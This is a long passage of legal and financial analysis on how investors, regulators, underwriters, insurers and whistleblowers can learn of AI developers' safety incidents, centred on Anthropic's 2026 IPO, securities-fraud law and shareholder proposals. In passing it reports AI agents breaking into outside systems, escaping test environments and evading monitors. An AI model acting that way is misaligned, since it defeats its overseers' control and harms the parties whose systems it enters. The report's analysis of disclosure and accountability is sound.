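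Anthropic did warn of harm to society in the filing, saying that AI could concentrate wealth and power and that misaligned systems could do large-scale harm through actions their operators cannot see. The passage is one of the broadest warnings in the document, but Carpenter found it on page 186, well after the "Risk Factors" section, which runs from page 26 to page 120.

That supports a second complaint, that the length of such a filing hides what matters. Mowshowitz described most of it as repetitive boilerplate that few people will read. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down the danger by treating existential risk briefly and in impersonal language. The length did not stop reporters from finding the four models and the delayed training run within a day. But ordinary investors mostly depend on those reporters, who can disagree about what they have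 read, as they did over the blackmail passage.

Candour has a price as well. Anthropic warned investors that others might use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

### What the SEC's staff can ask

Journalists could get few answers from Anthropic about the filing. The company declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times, citing the "quiet period", during which securities rules restrict what a company can tell the public about its offering. SEC staff, by contrast, could keep sending questions until they were satisfied.

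The staff can ask a company to explain its accounting, support a claim about its business or expand a warning. If Anthropic wrote that it had notified every affected party, the staff could ask how it knew. An SEC rule also lets them request certain recent engineering or management reports about a company's products. The company can ask for this material back after the review, and the public then never sees it.

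National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* tried to infer what SEC staff had asked by comparing the first confidential draft with the public filing. The table of Anthropic's contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing, while its categories changed and its footnotes grew. On 2 November, Anthropic filled it in with commitments of $895.4 billion. The analysis acknowledged that a company may revise a draft because its business has changed, without prompting from the SEC.

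The risk factors took up about 80 of 261 pages in the draft that Reuters saw, and 93 of 335 in the public version. The SEC may have asked for more, but Anthropic had new events to describe either way, because it submitted its first draft nearly two months before it announced the break-ins.

The letters between SEC staff and the companies will provide better evidence. SEC staff publish them no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so people who buy shares in the offering must decide without them. If Anthropic's statement took effect the day before trading began, its letters can be released from about 17 December 2026. SpaceX's have been eligible for release since mid-July. Once the letters are published, investors can search them for questions about safety incidents, although a company may ask to black out confidential parts of its replies.

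### What underwriters can ask

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's underwriters, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. When investors sue underwriters over a false prospectus, the banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe what the company wrote. This due-diligence defence gives the banks a financial reason to ask the company awkward questions.

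Underwriters cannot simply accept managers' answers. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the underwriters' defence because they had relied on what managers told them without checking it against contracts and minutes that they could easily have read. Underwriters have a lighter duty where a named expert vouches for part of the document, as an auditor does for the annual accounts. Unless an expert has done the same for a developer's account of its safety incidents, the underwriters must investigate that part themselves.

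A serious investigation of an AI developer would include reviewing its internal incident log and its correspondence with testing contractors, and interviewing the engineers who handled the worst cases. The public cannot obtain the incident reports that developers send to California, but the banks could ask the developer for copies of any it had sent. Just before the sale, the banks normally question managers again to learn whether anything has changed.

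Underwriters probably have better access to a developer's records than any other outsider who does not work on safety. But bankers and their lawyers are not trained to judge whether a model tried to evade its monitors, so they would need to hire someone who is. They also earn their fee only if the sale goes ahead. A bank that finds a problem will usually want the company to add a sentence to the risk factors, which protects the bank and informs the buyer.

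Shareholders do not see the questions, the answers or the banks' notes. They may get some of them through a lawsuit, if it reaches the stage where the court orders the parties to exchange documents. Otherwise, they see the results of this work only in the wording of the prospectus.

### What insurers can ask

An insurer that covers a company's directors against lawsuits can ask about known incidents, pending claims and internal controls before it sets a price. The insurer may be able to refuse payment later if an answer was false, so managers have reason to answer carefully. The insurer keeps the answers confidential, but shareholders may see a few hints of the outcome, such as a statement in the annual report that cover has become expensive or hard to get.

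Anthropic listed many risks it might need to insure against, including that its agents could cause bodily injury, damage expensive equipment or release hazardous substances. It said customers might sue even if they had set up and supervised the agent themselves. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe might be uninsurable and raised doubts about the insurance industry's "expertise". This matters for oversight because an insurer that does not understand a risk cannot price it or ask useful questions about it.

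Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any claim connected with AI, to use in policies that include directors' liability. An insurer that excludes AI claims has little reason to investigate a developer's safeguards. Specialist insurers will probably provide the remaining cover, and they may ask better questions but will write smaller policies.

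### What lenders can ask

A bank can demand early repayment if a borrower breaks the reporting conditions in its loan agreement. The bank only gets its money back however well the borrower does, so it pays close attention to what might go wrong.

Anthropic has almost no lenders of this sort. Its debt at the end of September was $6.2 billion, all of it in convertible notes issued to Amazon, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Amazon can convert these notes into shares, so it profits when Anthropic's value rises. Amazon is also a supplier and a large shareholder, so it has little reason to share bad news with other investors.

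Suppliers have far more at stake than lenders do. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is more than 140 times its debt. About $70 billion of that falls due within a year of September, while the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An incident that drove away customers could leave it unable to pay. Suppliers could ask for notice of serious incidents as a condition of the contract, as a bank would.

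Shareholders can sometimes find out whether a lender or supplier has such a right. A listed company must file its most important contracts with the SEC, although it may black out details that are both immaterial and treated by the company as confidential. Shareholders can check these contracts for clauses about security breaches, suspended services or legal violations, but the notices a developer later sends under those clauses stay private.

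## Securities suits, SEC enforcement and whistleblowers

Shareholders who suspect that a developer misled them can sue. If the suit survives long enough, the developer must hand over emails, memos and incident logs, but most suits over safety incidents would probably fail before then.

### The parts of a fraud claim

Suppose a listed developer writes in its annual report that its agents cannot reach the internet during tests, although agents have in fact done so several times. Six months later a newspaper reports this, and the share price drops from $100 to $92. An investor who paid $100 in between and still holds the shares could sue under Rule 10b-5, but would have to establish all of the following:

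- **A false or misleading statement about a material fact.** The sentence in the annual report would qualify if the access was important enough.
- **Intent.** The managers responsible knew that the sentence was false, or were reckless about it.
- **Reliance.** The investor need not have read the report. Since *Basic v. Levinson*, judges presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements, true or false, so anyone who trusted the price relied on them.
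- **A loss caused by the truth coming out.** In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough. An investor who sold before the newspaper story has no claim.
- **Damages.** If $3 of the $8 fall came from a general drop in AI shares that day, the investor can claim at most $5. Damages also cannot exceed the gap between the purchase price and the average price over the next 90 days. If that average is $97, the limit is $3.

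The presumption of reliance makes class actions practical. In a class action, one investor sues on behalf of everyone who bought during the same period. Without the presumption, a lawyer would have to show what each buyer had read. Someone with 50 shares in this example lost at most $250 to the lie, and no lawyer would take a case that small on its own.

### Promises too vague to be false

Courts dismiss claims over puffery, meaning statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over the company's promotion of an ethics code that its chief executive had broken. The judges considered the code aspirational. In the Google+ case, the same court let shareholders sue over Alphabet's unchanged risk factors but treated its more general assurances as puffery.

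Investors' suits do better when the company made specific claims about safety. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and published injury rates to support the claim. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. A federal judge let the shareholders' suit go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

The closest case to a suit over an AI developer's safety disclosures is the SEC's suit against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The SEC sued over a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described its password rules and access controls. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims over blog posts and press releases, which the judge considered puffery, but allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before that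 claim was decided.

A system card resembles that Security Statement. An investor can compare its claims about which tests the developer ran and what the results were with the records, but can't do this with a general statement that safety is at the heart of the company's work.

Safety frameworks contain both general and specific statements, and a developer can change the specific ones. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reported on a statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accused the company of using its reputation to win investors' confidence while retreating from earlier commitments. Its supporters included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In February, Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

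The criticism may be fair, but it would make a weak fraud claim. Anthropic changed the policy openly, nine months before the public could buy its shares. Private investors who bought while the commitment was in effect would have to show that managers never meant to keep it.

SEC staff may have prompted Anthropic to cut some of the puffery from its registration statement. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts and found that a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" had been cut. The author, a deal lawyer, inferred from such edits that the staff had objected, though the staff's letters were not yet public.

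Federal law also protects a listed company's predictions if the company attaches meaningful warnings to them. This protection does not cover predictions in IPO documents, but it will cover many of Anthropic's predictions from now on. Anthropic's lawyers can cite many warnings from its 93 pages of risk factors.

### Proving intent without documents

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 to discourage weak suits. An investor must now set out facts that support a "strong inference" of intent, and usually cannot demand documents until a judge has found the complaint adequate. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that the inference of fraud must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

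Alphabet's shareholders met this standard because the Wall Street Journal had already reported on the memo warning senior managers about the Google+ bug. An investor would have found it harder to meet in a case like OpenAI's, where managers saw their agents' messages before the Hugging Face attack but did not understand them. If OpenAI had been listed and had told investors in June that its agents were contained, it could have argued that its managers honestly believed this, and a judge might well have found confusion more likely than fraud. A developer with poor internal reporting therefore has a better defence than one whose engineers write clear memos to their managers.

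Investors' lawyers often try to get missing information by interviewing former employees. Judges give weight to these witnesses if the complaint shows that their jobs put them in a position to know what they describe. But an engineer who saw an incident may not know what the chief executive knew when the company published its annual report.

### Price falls too small to measure

Shareholders who can prove that a company lied may still recover nothing in court if the share price hardly moved. Economists look for a fall beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. If the share typically strays from that prediction by 1.5% a day, a fall must exceed about 2.9% before an economist can rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence. At a company worth $3 trillion, that is about $88 billion, so an incident could cost shareholders tens of billions without producing a statistically clear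 fall.

Alphabet's shares barely reacted to the Gemini break-ins, so shareholders who sued for fraud over the break-ins would have almost no damages to claim. They might also be unable to sue as a class. In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), the Supreme Court let companies rebut the presumption that investors relied on a false statement by showing that the statement had not affected the share price. A false statement can affect the price by keeping it from falling, but this is harder to show when the statement is vague. When investors sued Goldman Sachs over its claims of integrity, the bank argued that the claims were too vague to have affected its share price. An appeals court decertified the class in 2023, after more than a decade of litigation.

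An incident could move Anthropic's share price much further, but so can other news. The shares closed 8.5% down on their second day of trading, during a general sell-off in AI shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). If a newspaper had exposed a hidden incident that day, economists would have struggled to separate its effect from that of the sell-off.

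### Suits over a registration statement

Buyers who can rely on Section 11 of the Securities Act avoid several of these difficulties, including having to prove that anyone lied on purpose.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement that investors could rely on | The registration statement |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold at a distorted price | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
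| Intent | The investor must prove it | Irrelevant to the company's liability |
| Reliance | Presumed for widely traded shares | Usually unnecessary |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The defendants can reduce damages by proving another cause |
| Defendants besides the company | People responsible for the false statement | Directors, underwriters and named experts, unless they investigated with reasonable care |

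The difficult requirement is tracing the shares to the registration statement. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 11 covers only shares issued under the registration statement that the buyer says is misleading. Slack had listed without a conventional offering, and from the first day holders could sell about 118 million registered shares and 165 million shares exempt from registration. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares but could not show which kind he had.

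A conventional IPO usually avoids this problem at first because insiders agree not to sell for some months, which is called a lock-up. During that period, every share on the market comes from the offering. However, Dina (2026) reported in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day.

Unless Anthropic sold those staff shares under the same registration statement, tracing probably became harder within minutes of the opening. Brokers hold most American shares in a common pool at a central depository, which does not record where each share came from. Suppose staff sold 20 million exempt shares alongside the 980 million in the offering. An investor who then bought 50 shares would hold, on average, 49 from the offering, and would almost certainly hold at least one.

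Courts have rejected this statistical argument. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did so even though more than 99% of the available shares came from the offering when the investor bought. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Anthropic's home state, also requires specific facts about where the shares came from. Investors who bought Anthropic shares directly from the underwriters at $83 can meet that requirement. Those who bought on the exchange may have no Section 11 claim, even if they bought on the first morning.

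The offer price also limits Section 11 damages. The reporter Andrew Moran gave Anthropic's opening price as $111.50. A buyer at that price who could trace the shares and sold them at $75 would have lost $36.50 a share but could claim only $8, the drop from the $83 offer price. The shares closed at about $89 on their second day, so nobody had Section 11 damages to claim then. SpaceX's shares fell below their $135 offer price in mid-July.

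### SpaceX's barriers to suing

SpaceX's bylaws, which bind anyone who buys its shares, prohibit class actions. No other large listed company has gone as far to keep its shareholders from suing together.

Until 2025, the SEC effectively stopped companies from going public if they required shareholders to take disputes to arbitration, before a private tribunal instead of a court. In September of that year, it announced that such a requirement would no longer delay a company's registration statement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) noted that the SEC had left it to the courts to decide whether any particular arbitration clause was enforceable.

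Under the terms described in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, all shareholder disputes, including those under federal securities law, must first go to the Texas Business Court. If another court refuses to send a case there and no appeal remains, the case goes to arbitration. If the shareholder cannot be compelled to arbitrate, the case goes to the federal court in Houston, or to the local state courts if the federal court lacks jurisdiction. At every stage, shareholders must sue individually and without a jury, unless they bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. SpaceX may choose to ask for cases to be combined.

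In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), law professor Mohsen Manesh explained why SpaceX does not send every dispute straight to arbitration. Only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Texas state court cannot take them and they go to arbitration, where a federal statute strongly supports class-action bans. Section 11 claims can stay in the Texas court, but the ban is more vulnerable there because it is not part of an arbitration agreement.

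Manesh found that the arbitration closely resembles a federal lawsuit. The investor must meet the same demanding standard for pleading intent and faces the same limits on documents, and the tribunal must explain its decision in writing. If investors file more than three similar claims within three years, the first goes ahead while the others wait, but its outcome does not bind the other investors.

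SpaceX acknowledged to investors that pursuing a small claim in arbitration could cost more than the money at stake. The International Chamber of Commerce, whose rules would apply, has charged $5,000 to file a case. If fraud wiped 10% off the value of 100 shares bought at $135, the investor would lose $1,350. The cost of arbitration also makes it less likely that anyone will search xAI's records for evidence of an incident, and what a tribunal sees usually stays private.

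The plan could cause trouble for SpaceX too. Lawyers interviewed in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) expected court challenges and thought the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Large investors can also afford to sue alone.

Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta cannot simply copy SpaceX, a Texas corporation, because they are incorporated in Delaware, which prohibits corporations from forcing shareholders to arbitrate disputes about the company's internal affairs. A court might find that federal arbitration law overrides this ban, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Delaware does let companies require that Securities Act claims go to federal court. Its supreme court allowed this in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), which is cited in The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions*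 (2026). Shareholders can still bring class actions in federal court under such a clause.

SpaceX's early buyers may be able to trace their shares, because its filing said that certain existing shares could generally be resold only from 90 days after the offering. But they cannot sue as a class unless a court strikes down the ban on class actions. Anthropic's buyers can probably still sue as a class but may be unable to trace their shares.

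### Cases over exaggerated claims about AI

Regulators and investors have brought many cases over AI, mostly against companies that overstated their use of it. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about using AI. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that had misled investors about how much human help its drive-through ordering system needed.

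Private companies have faced similar charges. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, contract workers completed the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

A case over a hidden safety incident would be more complicated than these. An investigator can count how many purchases a machine completed, but may find it much harder to establish whether a developer understated the chance that its agents would escape a test. Shareholders have also lost cases in which companies mixed technical claims with optimism. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Tesla of exaggerating the abilities and safety of its self-driving software.

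By late November 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX over that year's AI safety incidents. Two likely reasons are that share prices fell only slightly and that investors generally have two years after discovering the facts to bring a Rule 10b-5 claim.

### What the SEC can do that investors cannot

A bylaw like SpaceX's does not bind the SEC, which can compel a company to produce documents before bringing any charges. The SEC does not need to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it, and for some charges it needs to show only negligence.

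The SEC's case against Boeing, for example, concerned public statements about safety. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, the company already knew that part of the flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

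The SEC could bring a similar case against a developer that reassured investors while its staff knew of a dangerous flaw. It can also investigate private companies, and in February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. But the Boeing case followed hundreds of deaths, and the SEC's decision to drop the SolarWinds case suggests that it has become more reluctant to pursue companies over how they describe their own security.

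### Two suits that shareholders did not bring

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that the groups want to block the companies from developing their models and accuse them of knowingly creating catastrophic risks. The groups do not claim to have lost money on shares, so they need not prove that investors were misled, but they must instead persuade a court to act against a danger to everybody.

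In September, paying subscribers to AI services had brought almost the opposite complaint. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they accused the developers of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown.

Shareholders might still learn something from either case. If a judge orders the developers to produce internal records, some may become public, and investors' lawyers could use them to meet the pleading standard in a securities suit.

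### Rewards and protection for employees who report

Employees can supply facts about intent that investors lack. The SEC pays a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the whistleblower's original information leads to penalties above $1 million. For a penalty the size of Boeing's, $200 million, the award would be $20 million to $60 million.

A whistleblower's information must concern a possible violation of securities law. An engineer who reports to the SEC that a model escaped its test environment therefore needs to connect this safety problem with something the company told investors, such as an assurance that no model had escaped.

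| Law | Staff of a private developer | Staff of a listed developer | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Protected if they report to the SEC | Protected if they report to the SEC | Securities violations |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Mostly not protected | Protected, including for reports to a supervisor | Securities violations and certain other frauds |
| California's SB 53 (2026) | Protected if their job involves the most serious safety risks | Same | Specific and substantial catastrophic dangers, or violations of SB 53 |
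| California's general whistleblower law | Protected | Protected | Any suspected violation of law |

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only after they have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI employee who tells only a manager that investors have been misled must therefore rely mostly on California law. Anthropic employees gained wider federal protection when the company listed its shares.

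SB 53 is valuable because it covers dangers even when no other law has been broken. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But it protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models and notices a problem may not be protected.

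### Agreements that keep employees quiet

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment and severance agreements were illegally restrictive. They said the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI had already been criticized for threatening to take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, and had said it would drop those terms.

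An SEC rule prohibits any company, listed or private, from impeding people who want to contact SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. In 2023 the SEC fined the private energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint about OpenAI.

Arbitration agreements can also keep an employee's case out of public view. On 10 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that eight engineers whom SpaceX fired over an open letter about Elon Musk could sue in open court, although all had agreed to arbitration. The ruling relied on a federal statute about sexual harassment, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. That statute would not help somebody fired for reporting a dangerous model. Sarbanes-Oxley also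 bans forced arbitration, but only for claims under the Act.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers, whether or not investors were misled, and would invalidate agreements that force them into arbitration. Congress had apparently not passed it by late November 2026.

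### The public warnings from Anthropic's staff

Some employees prefer to speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend. He also said that the risk from current models was low.

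State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that these statements created a dilemma for Anthropic. Its critics and opponents in court could quote its prospectus if it repeated them, but if the prospectus played down the danger, a senior employee would already have contradicted it in public.

The contradiction would be less serious in court than it sounds. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the opinion's basis. But the Court also said investors should expect some disagreement behind an opinion, so a company need not disclose, for example, a junior lawyer's doubts. Hubinger is senior, which helps an investor's argument, but he published his view seven weeks before the prospectus, so Anthropic could answer that investors already had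 it.

Neither man revealed a hidden incident, and an opinion about the future is unlikely to earn an SEC award. Public warnings also carry more legal risk for employees than reports to the authorities. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two employees whom Boeing fired for talking to a newspaper. An Anthropic engineer who knows a sentence in the prospectus is false would be safer reporting it to the SEC than posting about it online.

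## Votes, shareholder proposals and private engagement

Shareholders can ask a company for information without evidence that it did something wrong. They can put a written request to a vote at the annual meeting or ask managers privately. Neither method entitles them to an answer, and at most of the listed frontier developers, one or a few founders can outvote all other shareholders.

### How a shareholder proposal works

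Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote, and a proxy card, on which they can vote without attending. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder put a proposal in these documents at the company's expense. The text of the rule, in the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, requires the shareholder to have continuously held one of these amounts of voting shares:

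- $2,000 for at least three years
- $15,000 for at least two years
- $25,000 for at least one year

Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach these amounts. Each may submit one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting, and must offer times to discuss it with the company and hold the shares until the meeting.

The waiting periods delay shareholder proposals at newly listed companies. An investor who bought 302 Anthropic shares, worth just over $25,000, at the offer price of $83 on 19 November 2026 can submit a proposal from 19 November 2027 if the share price holds up. An investor who bought 25 shares that day must wait until November 2029. Anthropic will therefore probably not face a proposal from an IPO buyer until its 2028 meeting.

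A company may leave a proposal out on any of thirteen grounds. Suppose a shareholder asked Alphabet to publish a yearly list of cases in which its models had entered outside systems without permission. Alphabet's lawyers would probably consider three of them:

- **Ordinary business.** Companies may exclude proposals about their day-to-day operations, and SEC staff have long applied this to proposals that micromanage. Staff make an exception for significant policy issues, but in February 2025 they narrowed it to issues that are significant for the particular company.
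- **Substantial implementation.** Alphabet could argue that its system cards and safety reports already provide most of what the shareholder wants.
- **Relevance.** A company may exclude a proposal about operations that make up less than 5% of its assets, earnings and sales, unless the subject is otherwise significantly related to its business. This would hardly work for AI at Alphabet.

The shareholder would word the proposal as a request, because state law generally leaves directors to run the company and a binding order might be improper. The board may therefore lawfully ignore a proposal that wins 90% of the vote, though directors who do so risk losing votes at the next election. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) noted that companies can feel pressure to take even nonbinding proposals seriously.

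A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one for up to three years if the last one won less than 5% of the vote on the first attempt, 15% on the second, or 25% on the third or any later attempt.

### The SEC steps back

For decades, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement asked the SEC's staff whether they would object, and both sides usually accepted the answer. The staff stopped giving their views on most of these requests on 17 November 2025 and stopped answering altogether on 14 August 2026, according to Keel, May and colleagues' *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (2026). A company must still notify the SEC and the shareholder that it plans to exclude a proposal at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process*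 (2026). A shareholder who thinks the exclusion is wrong now has to sue.

Shareholders filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals in the 2026 season, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Three settled, two ended essentially in the company's favor and one in the shareholder's. Six is high by past standards, since Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted fewer than 30 such suits in the previous 50 years. Several New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a request for workforce diversity figures, and AT&T soon agreed to put it to a vote. Suing is usually too expensive for someone with $2,000 of shares, though a large pension fund can afford it.

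Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in 2026, 19% fewer than the year before, and 398 of them went to a vote. Proposals on social issues, which include most requests about AI, fell from 209 to 141. A&O Shearman suggested that shareholders had moved to governance topics, such as voting rules, that companies find harder to keep off the ballot.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It mainly argues, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that Congress never gave it authority over a matter that belongs to state law. A&O Shearman found this argument startling, since the rule is nearly 85 years old. It expected a court challenge and thought a final decision was unlikely to affect the 2027 season. The rule therefore still applies, without a referee for disputes over proposals, but it may be abolished before Anthropic's first public shareholders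 have held their shares long enough to use it.

Without the federal shareholder proposal rule, shareholders could still present proposals at the meeting, but they would generally have to send out their own voting materials unless state law or the company's bylaws entitled them to include their proposals in the proxy statement. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* described a related change that would make sending those materials less effective. At present, a shareholder who asks enough other holders for support can stop the company from using the proxies it has collected to vote against the proposal. Under the SEC's plan, the company could use those proxies anyway, except where a shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it.

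The SEC would also stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, according to Newsfile (2026). Investors use these notices to publish their voting arguments on the SEC's website, where other shareholders can find them beside the company's own filings.

### SpaceX's higher bar

SpaceX has already opted for stricter terms. Texas law lets a listed company require anyone who presents a proposal to hold a minimum stake, set at the lesser of $1 million in shares and a percentage of the company, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Adopts Additional Amendments*. To Vima's *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control* gave SpaceX's threshold as $1 million or 3%. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, mentioned only the 3% in its 2026 letter to the company, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*.

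At the offer price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion, while $1 million bought about 7,400 shares. If the $1 million threshold applies, as the statute implies, most pension funds can easily meet it. Texas also lets shareholders combine their holdings, but an investor with a few thousand dollars in SpaceX cannot submit a proposal alone.

The shareholder must also have held the stake for six months and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Elon Musk had about 82% after the offering, so on a literal reading a shareholder could meet the solicitation requirement by writing only to him. Courts have not yet decided how far a Texas company can rely on these terms to refuse a proposal that satisfies the federal rule, and they will not need to if the SEC abolishes that rule.

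### What shareholders have asked about AI

Shareholders began pressing the large technology companies about generative AI in 2023. The table covers some of the most prominent votes from the first two seasons. The boards opposed all of these proposals, and all failed.

| Company and date | Sponsor | Request | Votes in favour | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital, an investment firm | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 21% | Published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, as promised before the vote |
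| Amazon, May 2024 | AFL-CIO, the trade union federation | A new board committee on AI | About 10% | Published a safety framework in February 2025 |
| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% | Published a safety framework in February 2025 |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 18% | Updated its safety framework in February 2025 |
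| Alphabet, June 2024 | Trillium, an investment firm | Formal responsibility for AI in a board committee's charter | About 7% | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025 |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Report on how it obtains training data | About 36% | Published a second report on responsible AI in June 2025 |

None of the shareholders behind these proposals asked for a list of safety incidents. Arjuna came closest by asking how each company would measure and reduce the harm from misinformation. But a company could have answered in full without describing any case in which its model went wrong.

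In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders voted down a proposal seeking information on how well the company's human rights checks prevented customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. The Guardian had already obtained more information than the proposal sought. In August, it reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September.

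Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish safety frameworks. They would probably have published the ones in the table even if nobody had submitted a proposal, so crediting the votes with them would also be a mistake.

### Support outside the controlling group

Meta's 17% looks like a heavy defeat. But Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes, according to Texas Lawbook, and if he voted against the proposal, the result says much more about him than about the other shareholders. An investor can correct for this with the vote counts that companies must file on Form 8-K after a meeting:

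Support among other holders = votes for ÷ (votes for + votes against − controlling holder's votes)

The formula assumes that the controlling holder cast every vote against. Of every 1,000 votes that Meta's shareholders could cast, Zuckerberg has about 610 and everyone else has about 390. If other holders cast 80% of their votes, or 312, the total cast is 922, and the reported 16.7% in favour comes to 154 votes. Since the formula counts all of Zuckerberg's votes as against, those 154 came from other holders and make up about 49% of the 312 votes they cast.

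Whether Arjuna's proposal won a majority of Meta's independent shareholders depends on how many of them voted. Support among them was 43% if they all voted and 54% if only 70% did. In either case, the proposal was about as popular among them as the AFL-CIO's 2024 requests for AI reports were at Apple and Netflix, which have no controlling shareholder. Those requests won about 37% at Apple and 43% at Netflix.

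The SEC rules on whether a proposal can be resubmitted include no such correction. The next table shows how much support a proposal needs from the other shareholders to clear each threshold if they all vote and the controlling holder votes against it.

| Company | Controlling holder | Share of the general vote | Needed after one vote | After two | After three or more |
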